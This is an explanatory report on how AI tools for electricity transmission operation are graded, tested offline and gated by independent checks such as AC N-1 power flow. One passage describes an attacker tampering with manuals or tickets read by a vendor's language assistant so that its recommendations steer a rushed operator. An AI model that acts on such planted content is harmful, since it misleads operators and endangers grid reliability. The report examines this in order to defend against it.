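# Safety gates and operational validation for AI in electricity transmission system operation

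## How a transmission grid is run and where AI enters

A transmission system operator (TSO) runs a high-voltage electricity grid in real time, moving power from generators to large industrial sites and to the lower-voltage networks that serve towns and homes. ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, has 40 members from 36 countries (ENTSO-E, 2026). In parts of North America, an independent system operator or a regional transmission organisation does this work. One of them, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), manages 90% of the state's electric load, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

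A wrong switching or dispatch decision on a transmission grid can black out a region. Transmission system operators (TSOs) and researchers are building AI tools that forecast conditions, speed up security calculations or propose actions. Laws, standards and working practices now affect what evidence a tool needs before operators rely on it. Safety gates are the checkpoints where a tool, or one of its proposals, can be stopped.

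### What operators watch and decide

Operators work mainly through the energy management system (EMS), the control room's central software. According to NERC, which sets reliability standards in North America, the purpose of the EMS is to keep operators aware of the state of the grid and let them control equipment remotely (NERC, 2021).

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes how the parts connect in American control rooms. Field equipment sends measurements every few seconds over a data and command link called SCADA. Even a small grid operator receives thousands of them. A program called the state estimator fits these readings, some of which are missing or wrong, to a model of the grid and produces one consistent picture of flows and voltages. Security calculations use that picture to show what would happen if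 something failed. The control room operator weighs the results against experience and written procedures, chooses an action, and either sends a command through SCADA or gives the order by voice to a field crew or another control centre. Software adjusts generator output continuously, but people take most other control actions.

In the European Union the main rulebook is *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017). It requires each TSO to monitor power flows, voltages, frequency, reserves, generation and load in real time. If software for security analysis is unavailable for more than 30 minutes, the grid is in the "emergency state" even when every line is within its limits. Such outages are a practical concern. To prepare guidance on losing EMS functions, a NERC working group analysed 521 EMS events reported between October 2013 and April 2019.

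### Limits and the loss of one element

Operators give much of their attention to thermal and voltage limits. A thermal limit is the maximum current that a line or transformer can carry without overheating, though some equipment tolerates a short overload. Voltage limits define an acceptable range. Voltage below this range can be an early sign of collapse, and voltage above it can damage equipment or make generators disconnect. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lines supply reactive power when lightly loaded, which raises voltage, and absorb it when heavily loaded, which lowers voltage.

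A contingency is the loss of an element such as a line, transformer or generator. Engineers write N-0 for the grid with everything in service as planned and N-1 for the grid after the loss of any one element. A grid is N-1 secure if no such loss would break a limit.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the rule on a training model in which one of three parallel lines is already out and the other two each carry about 70% of their thermal limit. Neither line is overloaded, but if one trips, the other would have to carry both loads, roughly 140% of its limit. It would then trip as well, shifting its load to other lines. The computer calculation in the example gives an overload of 34.8%, slightly below the operator's mental estimate of 40%.

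Contingency analysis runs this test by simulating every loss on a list. The EU regulation requires it at least every 15 minutes. North American standards require it at least every 30 minutes, but most utilities run it every five, which leaves time to repair the model if the software fails to find a solution. For an area as large as the western United States, one run may cover more than 9,000 contingencies.

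Each simulation is a power flow calculation: given what generators feed in and consumers draw, it finds the flow on every line. The full version, AC power flow, solves non-linear equations that include voltage and reactive power. DC power flow is a linear shortcut for the same alternating-current grid. For a line without losses between points 1 and 2, the two versions are:

- AC: P = (V₁V₂ / X) · sin(θ₁ − θ₂)
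- DC: P ≈ (θ₁ − θ₂) / X

Here P is the power flow, V the voltage, θ the phase angle (the timing of the voltage wave) and X the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The DC shortcut sets every voltage to its nominal value and assumes small angles. It is fast and often good enough for checking thermal limits, but it cannot find voltage violations because it holds voltage fixed.

Even the AC version of the N-1 check can miss failures. Anderson and colleagues point out that it compares the steady states before and after a loss and assumes that the grid survives the transition. It also generally treats equipment that would trip as a result of the loss as still in service. An AI proposal can therefore pass an N-1 check and still leave the grid exposed to instability or further trips.

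### Congestion and remedial actions

Congestion means that actual or forecast flows would break the grid's limits. The European Union's guideline on capacity allocation and congestion management defines a remedial action as any measure, manual or automatic, that a TSO applies to maintain operational security. Operators first try the free measures, which are switching lines or connecting devices that raise or lower voltage. Changing the output of power stations, known as redispatch, costs money. Operators cut off customers only as a last resort.

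Redispatch is expensive enough to explain much of the interest in AI. The 2025 paper *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* puts Germany's congestion costs at about €2.8 billion for 2024. Switching inside a substation can reroute power at almost no cost, but just 20 independent switches allow more than a million combinations. A change of layout can also cause a failure or a short circuit, and the EU regulation requires TSOs to weigh that risk.

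### AI along the timescales of operation

Planners decide weeks ahead which lines can come out of service for maintenance. In *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control*, Holzhueter, Lytaev and colleagues (2025) study neural networks suited to data about connected points, for use in outage planning and congestion management.

The day before delivery, and again on the day itself as forecasts change, TSOs simulate the coming hours and prepare remedial actions. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that recommends switching actions at this stage to operators at the Dutch TSO TenneT.

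Closer to real time, ERCOT has machine-learning tools that forecast the charge of grid batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers, in five-minute steps for the next two hours.

Automatic protection relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, with no person involved. ENTSO-E's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an overview for its members, lists deep-learning detection and classification of line faults among the possible applications of AI. Human approval cannot serve as a safeguard for AI used at that speed.

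### Five kinds of use

Timescale alone says little about how much harm a tool could do. What the tool produces matters at least as much.

**Forecasting** estimates demand, wind output or some other quantity, and people or conventional software decide what to do with the estimate. A bad forecast does harm indirectly, for instance by leaving too little reserve on a cold evening. ERCOT averages the outputs of seven models in its battery and demand tools and adds a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

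**Fast approximation** replaces full power flow calculations or ranks cases for them. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single outages but 499,500 possible pairs of outages, far too many for routine AC simulation. The 2026 paper *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* describes models that score outages by severity and pass the worst to a full calculation. The danger is that a model scores a severe outage as harmless, so nobody checks it.

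Anderson and colleagues found few if any machine-learning tools for contingency analysis in utility control rooms as of 2024. They attributed this to the constantly changing layout of the grid, which makes valid training data hard to produce. Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, address part of that problem. They train one neural network on the intact grid only, then estimate the state after a line loss by repeating the calculation until the answer settles. They also derive conditions that guarantee it will settle, which held for every contingency they tried on a standard 118-node test grid, far smaller than a national network. Contingency analysis can also be made faster without AI. Artoisenet and Verstraete (2026), in *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment*,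 report average speed-ups of 14 to 18 times over a common open-source program by reworking the conventional mathematics.

**Recommendation** tools go a step further and propose what to do. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) adapts a game-playing algorithm to a simulated grid of 118 substations. The tool offers the operator a set of switching actions in under a second, with N-1 analysis of the results, and the operator picks one. A mathematically sound proposal can still be unacceptable to operators. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues showed proposed layouts to operators, asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why, and turned the answers into constraints for the software.

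**Language-model assistants** answer questions, search documents or run other software on request. The French TSO RTE has a chatbot for technical documentation, and *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first version of a system in which language models run grid simulations for engineers. The obvious hazard is that an assistant may give an invented number in a fluent answer. Poor records are another hazard. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

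In **direct control**, the AI tool sends commands to equipment without a person deciding each one. None of the TSO applications in ENTSO-E's overview clearly does this, and the overview describes TenneT's tool as support, "not full automation".

These kinds can combine in one product. A language model might call a fast approximation, then recommend an action on the strength of it.

### Why grid operators are cautious

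Failures on a grid can spread faster than people can act. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) sets out the sequence. At 12:32:57 generators in Granada producing 355 MW disconnected. Rising voltage then disconnected another 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later, and each loss raised the voltage further. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first disconnection, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding activated but could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage.

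In the minutes before the collapse, operators followed an agreed protocol to calm oscillations on the grid. The measures worked, but as a side effect they left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. The blackout is evidence against relying on people alone. Shunt reactors absorb reactive power and lower voltage, but Spain's operators switched them by hand and could not connect the remaining ones in time.

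Severe events are also rare in the data. The panel called this blackout the first of its kind, so earlier records of European operations held no example to train or test a tool on. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Assured Autonomy* that average performance is a weak guide where rare failures cause most of the losses. A tool can be right on thousands of ordinary days without having been tested on a severe event.

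The grid itself keeps changing. Lines go out for maintenance, and new solar parks and data centres alter the flows. For this reason, ERCOT lists the continuous retuning of models among its barriers to machine learning. AI tools may also change the system. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* recounts simulations in which overall performance began to fall as more operators gained AI, partly because those without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves. This result comes from a working paper, but testing one tool at one operator would not reveal such an effect.

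### Two kinds of gate

A pre-release gate is a decision point that a tool cannot pass to the next stage of use until the responsible people have accepted specified evidence. A runtime gate is an automatic check outside the AI model that can block an individual proposal during operation. For example, an N-1 calculation can reject a proposed switching action. Either kind of gate is binding if neither the project team, the vendor nor the AI tool can waive it alone.

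Tests before release can expose a tool that is unreliable in general, but they cannot cover every future state of the grid. A runtime gate checks the actual proposal in the current state, but only for the problems it calculates, so a gate that uses DC power flow will miss voltage problems. It also matters that the gate sits outside the model. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) tested a control room assistant with four language models on a simulated grid fed by measurements. The combined safeguards worked with all four models but failed when the researchers removed the layer outside the model.

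An AI tool is usually first graded by its possible consequences and its authority, then tested offline on past data and simulated grids. The next stage is shadow running, where the tool works on live data but its output doesn't affect decisions. In advisory use, the stage after that, operators see the output but make every decision and carry out every action themselves. Limited or wider authority to act comes last, if at all. This order is reconstructed from documented cases and guidance, and no single standard sets it out.

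## Grading an AI tool by its consequences and authority

Testing an AI tool takes time and money, and a demand forecast needs less scrutiny than software that opens circuit breakers. Operators therefore need to grade each tool early to decide how much evidence to require for it. They waste effort on a harmless tool if they set the grade too high, and they let a dangerous one into the control room after light testing if they set it too low.

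### What sets the grade

Grading naturally starts with the worst harm that a wrong output could plausibly cause. The European electricity sector has a model for this in cybersecurity. *Supporting document risk assessment methodology* describes an index that measures the impact of a cyber-attack against "high-impact" and "critical-impact" thresholds. The index uses only metrics relevant to the company and the process, so voltage and frequency may matter only for TSOs. The thresholds also account for an attack that hits several companies at once. One vendor's AI model running in several control rooms would raise a similar concern, because every copy could make the same mistake at the same time.

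Authority is how far the tool acts without a person. VDE's *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung*, from the German electrical engineering association, adapts the levels of self-driving cars to grid operation:

- **Level 0:** operators decide and act, using measurements and remote controls.
- **Level 1:** software informs operators (1a) or proposes actions to them (1b).
- **Level 2:** operators start a function, which then acts without further approval.
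- **Level 3:** a function starts by itself when a condition that operators have set in advance occurs.
- **Level 4:** the grid runs automatically in normal operation and common faults, and operators step in for rare events.
- **Level 5:** the grid needs no operator.

VDE puts load forecasts at level 1a, redispatch support at 1b, switching programmes at 2 and protection relays at 3, and found nothing above level 3 in control rooms. Relays act without anyone's approval, but operators trust them because engineers can test their fixed logic, so authority alone can't determine a tool's grade. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses a similar five-level scale for AI agents, from a user who directs every action to one who can only watch.

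Whether the tool can write to control systems is a separate matter. German grid operators exchange data between their control systems, but the company that would carry out a command always checks it first. A tool with no link to SCADA may still write indirectly by changing a line limit or a schedule that other software reads.

How quickly an error takes effect determines whether anyone can step in. Operators have hours to correct a bad day-ahead forecast, but they had only seconds to respond in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. An error can also lie dormant for years, as when a wrong setting on a protection relay has no effect until a fault occurs and the relay fails to isolate it. Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026) use relay settings as the case study in their paper on trustworthy AI, written for CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers.

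The last factor is whether an independent safeguard would catch the error. Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik*, place AI uses on a matrix whose axes are the consequences of a wrong output and the ease of checking it. They advise grid operators to start with uses that are either low-risk or easy to check. Switching proposals are fairly easy to check, since a conventional power flow calculation can test them. But the safeguard must be independent of the tool, because if both read the same faulty measurement, they may well agree on the wrong answer.

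### Scoring a project and the organisation behind it

Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, called COGNITO, is an online self-assessment for grid operators of all sizes, including independent system operators. Staff work through five steps:

1. They rate the organisation's current capabilities from 1 to 5 and note where AI could help.
2. They match each opportunity to a use case in a catalogue arranged by risk and by the maturity of the technology.
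3. They assess their own organisation's risks, data, budget, staff, governance and objectives.
4. They describe what they would build or buy, how it would fit existing work and how they would measure success.
5. They decide which safeguards the tool needs.

The first two steps and the risk part of step 3 produce a report with a risk score from 1 to 45 and an analysis of consequences in nine categories, including safety, continuity of service and damage to assets. Idaho National Laboratory considers this enough for an initial decision to proceed or stop. The full assessment adds a project plan with criteria for moving from pilot to production.

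Separating step 2 from step 3 is valuable because a voltage-control tool carries much the same inherent risk everywhere, but the overall risk is higher at a utility where nobody can maintain the model.

In step 5, staff consider, for example, whether operators could take over without restarting the system and whether the tool would fall back on conservative rules when its confidence drops. Tools with higher consequences need stronger safeguards, but the laboratory prescribes no mandatory checklist. The organisation does its own scoring, so a poor score is a warning that managers can ignore unless the organisation's own rules make it a binding gate.

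### Ranking tools against each other

In *AI systems in the energy sector* (June 2026), Heymann, Huang and colleagues compare tools with one another. Their method could help a company or regulator decide which tools to examine first. They estimate that Switzerland alone might have 3,000 to 6,000 AI systems to compare if each electricity market participant used five to ten.

Assessors answer yes or no to seven criteria, and each yes counts against the tool:

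- **Human input:** it processes people's observations, reports or behaviour.
- **Live data:** it uses data as they arrive, for operational decisions.
- **Privacy:** its data could identify individuals or reveal their habits.
- **Black box:** experts cannot readily interpret the model.
- **Self-updating:** the model changes after release without human validation.
- **Automation:** its output triggers action without human approval.
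- **Wide harm:** a malfunction could spread beyond the local area.

A technique called PROMETHEE II then compares every pair of tools on every criterion. It gives each tool a net score between −1 and 1, where lower means riskier. With yes/no answers, the mathematics reduces to a weighted count. For m tools, and weights that add up to 1:

score = C − (m / (m − 1)) × (total weight of the criteria answered yes)

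C is the same for every tool in the comparison. If all criteria weigh the same, the ranking is simply a count of yes answers, as the results for six tools in electricity transmission and energy policy show:

| Tool | Criteria answered yes | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining supply shortages in market simulations | Wide harm | +0.457 |
| ENTSO-E's demand forecast | Automation, wide harm | +0.286 |
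| Language model for grid connection requests | Human input, privacy, black box | +0.114 |
| Stability assessment in real time | Live data, black box, self-updating, automation, wide harm | −0.229 |
| Estimating Swiss electricity savings | Live data, privacy, black box, self-updating, automation | −0.229 |
| Autonomous switching | All except human input | −0.400 |

The minus sign on the demand forecast's score in the paper is a misprint, because the forecast's seven component scores average +0.286 and the six net scores must add up to zero.

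Two tools tie at −0.229, although one assesses whether the grid would survive a fault and the other estimates how much electricity the Swiss saved during a campaign. The tie shows a weakness of equal weights, which let the privacy risk of the Swiss tool count for as much as regional harm. Heymann and colleagues chose PROMETHEE partly to stop a good answer on one criterion from fully offsetting a bad one on another, but it does not prevent this when the answers are yes or no.

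Six experts also supplied weights, and four of them had three years of experience or less. Each expert sorted cards by importance, added blank cards to widen the gaps, and stated how many times more important the top group was than the bottom one. Five gave the greatest weight to widespread harm, so the stability tool rates as riskier than the Swiss one.

The researchers then drew weights at random from the range the experts had given. Autonomous switching came last in every run, and the shortage tool came first in almost all. The middle of the ranking is less certain. On the published weights, three experts would rank the demand forecast as riskier than the language model for connection requests, and three would rank it as less risky. Heymann and colleagues deliberately leave regulators and companies to set the cut-off above which strict testing begins.

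### Rating the process before the tool

*Evaluation of the impact of the AI act on transmission system operators* (Pisz-Weglarz, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Wien, starts from the operator's work instead. It addresses a gap in European law, which treats AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk but leaves TSOs unsure which tools that covers.

Under the scheme, a TSO first rates each of its operations as high, medium or low risk, which helps it identify those that count as managing and operating critical infrastructure. It then assesses how safety-critical the AI is within each operation. The TSO uses both assessments to form a reasoned view of which AI tools must meet the full legal requirements.

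Pisz-Weglarz adds a process for acting on that result. The process builds on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and adds controls where the law requires more than the standard. A responsibility matrix divides the tasks between grid and IT specialists.

The case study of Austrian Power Grid (APG), Austria's TSO, describes organisational measures and risk mitigation already in place there. It supports the thesis's argument that a TSO can comply largely through its existing structures. APG describes its AI work as a strategic and organisational realignment of the company as well as a technical effort. One company's experience is reasonable evidence that the approach is workable, but determining whether the grades match real danger would require a record of tools and their failures.

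Rating the process first is useful because the same forecast matters more when it sets reserves than when it appears in an annual report. However, *Being Accountable is Smart* (2024) argues that the legal term "safety component" covers only some of the functions AI could perform on a grid. An operator that starts from the legal definition and grades tools only to settle their legal status could miss other tools that deserve testing.

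### Where the methods would disagree

The language model for connection requests uses private data and is opaque. Heymann and colleagues count both against it, so it looks riskier than a demand forecast when the factors are weighted equally. Under the thesis's scheme, it would probably get a low rating because it serves an office process far from live operation, and that rating would be decisive.

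If two operators used the same forecasting tool in the same way, Heymann's criteria would give both the same result, but COGNITO could give a worse assessment to the one with poor data and no specialists.

Heymann and COGNITO also treat safeguards differently. None of Heymann's seven criteria covers an independent check, so placing an N-1 calculation between a switching tool and the grid would not change the tool's rank. COGNITO covers such checks in detail, but mostly in step 5, after the risk score. A TSO deciding how thoroughly to test one tool would probably do best to rate the process first and then use COGNITO's questions about the organisation. Heymann's ranking is better suited to sorting a large portfolio of tools.

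### Permitted failure rates

Unlike these grades, functional safety, the engineering of equipment that protects people from hazards, limits how often a tool may fail. Under its general standard, IEC 61508, engineers work out how much risk a safety function must remove and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A higher level requires more reliable hardware and stricter engineering, operation and maintenance, as *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains.

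For functions that act only when needed, such as an emergency trip, the target is a probability of failure on demand. Other targets are hourly rates. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, lists the tolerable rates of hazardous failure, which convert into years as follows:

| Level | Hazardous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
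| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

According to the same paper, the typical accuracy target for AI models is 80–99%. A model that is right 99% of the time and produces an output every five minutes makes 0.12 errors an hour, 12,000 times the loosest limit for SIL 1. If an independent check caught all but one in 1,000 of those errors, the rate would still be 12 times that limit, unless most of the errors were harmless.

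Proving a low failure rate by observation is hardly practical. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, or about 340 and 34,000 years. Even if all 40 members of ENTSO-E ran the same tool, demonstrating SIL 1 would take more than eight years. Retraining the model could restart the count, and good results on one grid might not carry over to another.

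Engineers face a similar difficulty with ordinary software, and they handle it by following rigorous development methods instead of counting failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that this falls short for machine learning because a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it learns. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) adds that failures often follow a shift between the training data and live conditions, which reviewing design documents or code will not reveal. It proposes monitoring for such shifts during operation and using the results in the safety analysis.

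A single failure rate can also mislead. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives one for an image detector in an emergency braking system by treating the detector's mistakes as random. But the detector is deterministic, so in the worst case it fails consistently across a sequence of images. Similarly, a grid model that misjudges a certain pattern of flows would misjudge it again at the next five-minute run, so repeated runs would give little extra protection.

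For these reasons, safety systems that comply with IEC 61508 normally contain no AI, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), although the standard does not advise against using it at SIL 1. A more practical approach is to put conventional protection around the model. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) points to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. Engineers can then assign the integrity level to the conventional safeguard.

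The CIGRE paper sets criteria that allow or prohibit each move from the requirements stage to offline development and then to supervised operation. Grading fits the requirements stage, before anyone has invested in a model and has a reason to defend it.

### Four tools graded

The grades below are illustrative and do not come from any operator. Each grade starts from the harm an error would cause if nobody caught it. Write access and speed raise the grade, and only a safeguard that would catch the error lowers it.

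| Tool | Worst plausible harm | Authority (VDE level) | Write access | Error takes effect in | Independent safeguard | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead demand forecast | Too little reserve | Informs (1a) | None | Hours | Second forecast | Low |
| Language assistant | Wrong limit or procedure in an answer | Informs (1a) | None, read-only | Minutes | Operator checks the source document | Medium |
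| Switching recommender | Overload that spreads across a region | Proposes (1b) | None | Minutes to hours | N-1 check with AC power flow | High |
| Automatic voltage controller | Regional voltage collapse | Acts on a preset condition (3) | Yes | Seconds | Fixed limits and protection relays | Highest |

The forecast gets a low grade because its errors resemble those of conventional forecasts, which operators already manage. Stiasny and colleagues describe the usual consequence of an error as the cost of buying or selling the difference on short-term markets. The grade would rise if the forecast set reserves automatically.

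The language assistant stays out of the top grades because it has read-only access, but a power flow calculation cannot check the text it writes. Its permissions can also expand, and it would need a new grade if its simulation results went straight into an operating plan. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* lists role-based access control and traceable actions among the requirements for assistants that run simulations.

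The AC check lowers the switching recommender's risk but would miss some kinds of instability. The tool resembles TenneT's GridOptions, which, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), is expected to expand from operational planning to real-time use. Real-time use would raise the grade because operators would have less time to think.

In this illustration, a low grade would require tests on past data and monitoring after release, and a high grade would add shadow running and a runtime gate. The automatic controller would also need conventional safeguards with their own integrity level.

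### When advice steers the decision

Grading by formal authority can underrate tools that only recommend actions. Under Heymann and colleagues' rules, a dashboard that recommends switching actions does not count as automation, because an operator must approve them. If an assessor applies their criteria to the illustrative tools, the switching recommender meets the criteria for black box and wide harm, the assistant meets those for human input and black box, and the forecast meets those for automation and wide harm, as it does in the paper. All three tie when the criteria have equal weights. With the weights of four of the six experts, the forecast ranks as riskier than the switching recommender, which is hard to accept.

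The operator's approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. *SoK* (2026) describes a scenario in which a transmission operator uses a vendor's language assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. Someone facing many alarms and little time may accept its recommendation because it appears to follow procedure. An attacker who had tampered with one of those documents could then influence the decision without touching a control system.

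Besides the risk of over-reliance, a tool can limit the options an operator sees. If it presents only three switching plans, the operator may choose the best of them and never learn that a safer one existed.

Developers also have an incentive to choose the advisory label. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, writes that a rigorous safety case for AI is currently difficult in machine protection and recommends assistance functions that make no formal contribution to reducing risk. This advice is sensible as long as people can do the job without the assistant.

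A better grade would rest on how people use the tool. Heymann and colleagues suggest classifying automation by several levels of autonomy instead of yes or no. An operator could also record how often staff follow the tool's proposals, how long they have to judge them and whether they could find their own answer in that time. High acceptance may only mean that the tool is good, so it is more informative to measure how often staff accept wrong proposals. If they usually accept them, the tool belongs in the same grade as one that acts by itself.

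## Testing on past data and simulated grids

Once a tool has a grade, testers first run it offline, with no connection to the live grid. They can replay last winter's grid states, or use a simulator to cut lines that no operator would cut in reality. Offline tests are a good way to find bad tools, but even a long run without failures is limited evidence that a tool is safe.

### What testers measure

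Testers check a tool that estimates power flows by comparing its figure for each line with that of a trusted AC power flow program. If a tool proposes actions, they simulate each action in that program and count the limits it breaks, both with the grid intact (N-0) and after each loss on the N-1 list. I-NERGY's *AIRGo*, software from an EU-funded project, lets an evaluator simulate an AI agent's proposed actions to see whether they are feasible and whether they improve the situation.

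Grid layouts change often, so the tests need layouts absent from the training data. Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, found that leading models performed well on an ordinary grid but were significantly less accurate with one line out of service. Testers who split their data at random could miss this, because neighbouring hours with the same layout would be in both the training and test sets. It is safer to keep whole layouts out of the training data and, for tests of extreme weather, whole storms or cold spells.

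A storm can also create conditions that a model's training data doesn't cover. *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* (Kok, van den Brom and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind speeds above those in the training data. Wind farms might produce a great deal of power or shut down for safety, and the model may have no basis for predicting which. The framework is a draft from a European measurement project, and its main example is forecasting congestion on distribution grids.

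Measurements go missing or arrive wrong, so testers remove and corrupt them on purpose. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) simulates faults on a double line, trains grid protection models, and then limits the measurements in a controlled way to find which ones the models depend on. Kok and colleagues warn that even correcting a biased sensor may worsen the performance of a model trained on its readings.

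Speed is often the reason for using AI. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, tested neural networks that replace the conventional search for the cheapest generator settings within the grid's limits. One design predicts the generator settings, leaves the rest to a conventional power flow program, and is 40 to 140 times faster than a full conventional solution. The other predicts every voltage directly and is 6,780 to 60,397 times faster, but its answers don't quite balance supply and demand. A useful timing test includes any follow-up calculation and reports the slowest case as well as the average.

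Finally, testers need to know what would have happened without the tool. They can compare its output with that of conventional software on the same cases, or with the decisions operators made at the time. Operators' past decisions are an imperfect standard, so if the tool proposes something different, only a simulation can show whether its choice was better.

Past records also omit the overloads that operators acted to prevent. Kok and colleagues explain that a model trained on such records may learn that overloads don't happen, and so never predict one. Developers have to estimate what the load would have been without the operators' action, and testers have to make the same correction before they score the forecasts.

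### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a line is overloaded in 1% of hours. A model that never predicts an overload is right 99% of the time and useless.

Giraud and colleagues found the same problem on a simulated grid of 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Across 5,000 test cases, the voltage-predicting network with ordinary training exceeded generator limits by an average of 0.021 per unit (pu), or about 2 MW, since 1 pu of power is normally 100 MW on these benchmark grids. Its worst violation was 3.80 pu, or about 380 MW.

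Adding up results across a grid can hide errors in much the same way. On a 793-bus grid, the same type of network matched 99.2% of total demand for active power, but an average of only 89.5% at individual loads. The total matched better because surpluses in some places cancelled shortfalls in others, even though a distant surplus does not relieve a line near a shortfall.

Kok and colleagues recommend splitting results by type of location, season, weather, weekday and time of day. They also recommend searching for the small input changes that worsen the answers most, since averages can hide an occasional very bad answer. A missed overload may ruin equipment, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary intervention, so it makes little sense to count them equally.

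Scoring a forecasting model only on overloads would also be a mistake. Kok and colleagues point out that this can favour models that predict loads poorly in general, which makes their success on overloads harder to trust. A good set of tests therefore includes an overall measure, but doesn't let a good average make up for a dangerous failure.

### An acceptance criterion that a tool can fail

A usable criterion includes a claim, a test set, a threshold and a model version. The invented example below is for a tool that recommends switching actions.

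| Part | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The tool proposes safe actions | No proposal causes a new thermal or voltage violation, at N-0 or after any loss on the N-1 list, according to an AC power flow |
| Test set | Historical data | 600 congested situations from three years, at most one per day, 100 of them with layouts absent from training |
| Threshold | High accuracy | No new violation in any case, and an answer within 60 seconds in every case |
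| Version | The current model | Version 2.3, with fixed model weights, software and settings |

A criterion that only requires the tool to cause no new violations would pass a tool that always recommends doing nothing. A second criterion must cover usefulness, for instance by requiring the tool to relieve congestion at least as often as the conventional software does. Someone other than the developers should set both criteria before the test, because it is tempting to relax a threshold that the tool has narrowly missed.

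Once developers have studied a model's failures on a test set and retrained the model on them, a good score on the same cases is also weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) sensibly keeps training and validation cases separate. When a check finds counterexamples, it adds them and similar cases to the training data, then validates the model on separate, larger grid layouts.

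### Grid2Op and AI4REALNET's protocol

Replaying past records is not enough to test a tool whose actions change what happens next. Grid2Op is an open-source simulator for testing such tools. At each step, an AI agent receives the state of a simulated grid and chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the resulting power flows. According to LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software, developers use Grid2Op to train, validate and compare agents.

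Public competitions have shown how to make such tests demanding. Marot (2022) describes one with 24 test scenarios, each covering a week in five-minute steps. In one track, an opponent could attack ten of the lines. In the other, agents trained on five energy mixes, labelled from 1x to 3x, and then faced four they had not seen: 1.7x, 2.2x, 2.7x and 3.2x. Only 3.2x lies outside the training range, so most of that test measured how well agents handled mixes that fell between those they had trained on. The score combined operating cost with avoiding blackouts, which is reasonable for ranking competitors, but a TSO would want to see the blackouts separately.

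AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic, uses Grid2Op in its own evaluation. Its protocol, known as deliverable D4.1, comprises 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's account of the project. These totals cover all three sectors, so only some of them concern grids. The indicators fall under three headings:

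- technical performance, and how well it holds up on larger problems
- robustness and safety
- the balance between AI and human control.

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides validation into two campaigns. The human factors include workload, trust and usability, and testing them requires people at a screen as well as a simulator.

Separate software agents simulate failures and cyberattacks. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tests this approach in Grid2Op on a 14-bus grid over 35 episodes, with missing data, wrong data and deliberate attacks. The agents corrupt the data the AI tool receives but do not alter the simulated grid, so if a line overloads, the cause is the tool's reaction and not a second fault on the grid. The paper measures robustness and resilience separately. In AI4REALNET's protocol, resilience depends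 on how well performance recovers after a disturbance.

AI4REALNET's *grid2op scenario* lists three kinds of attacker that the project has planned. One makes random changes, one estimates which changes would do the most damage, and one learns how to do damage by trial and error. The random attacker's changes resemble ordinary sensor faults, while the other two attackers are closer to a worst-case search.

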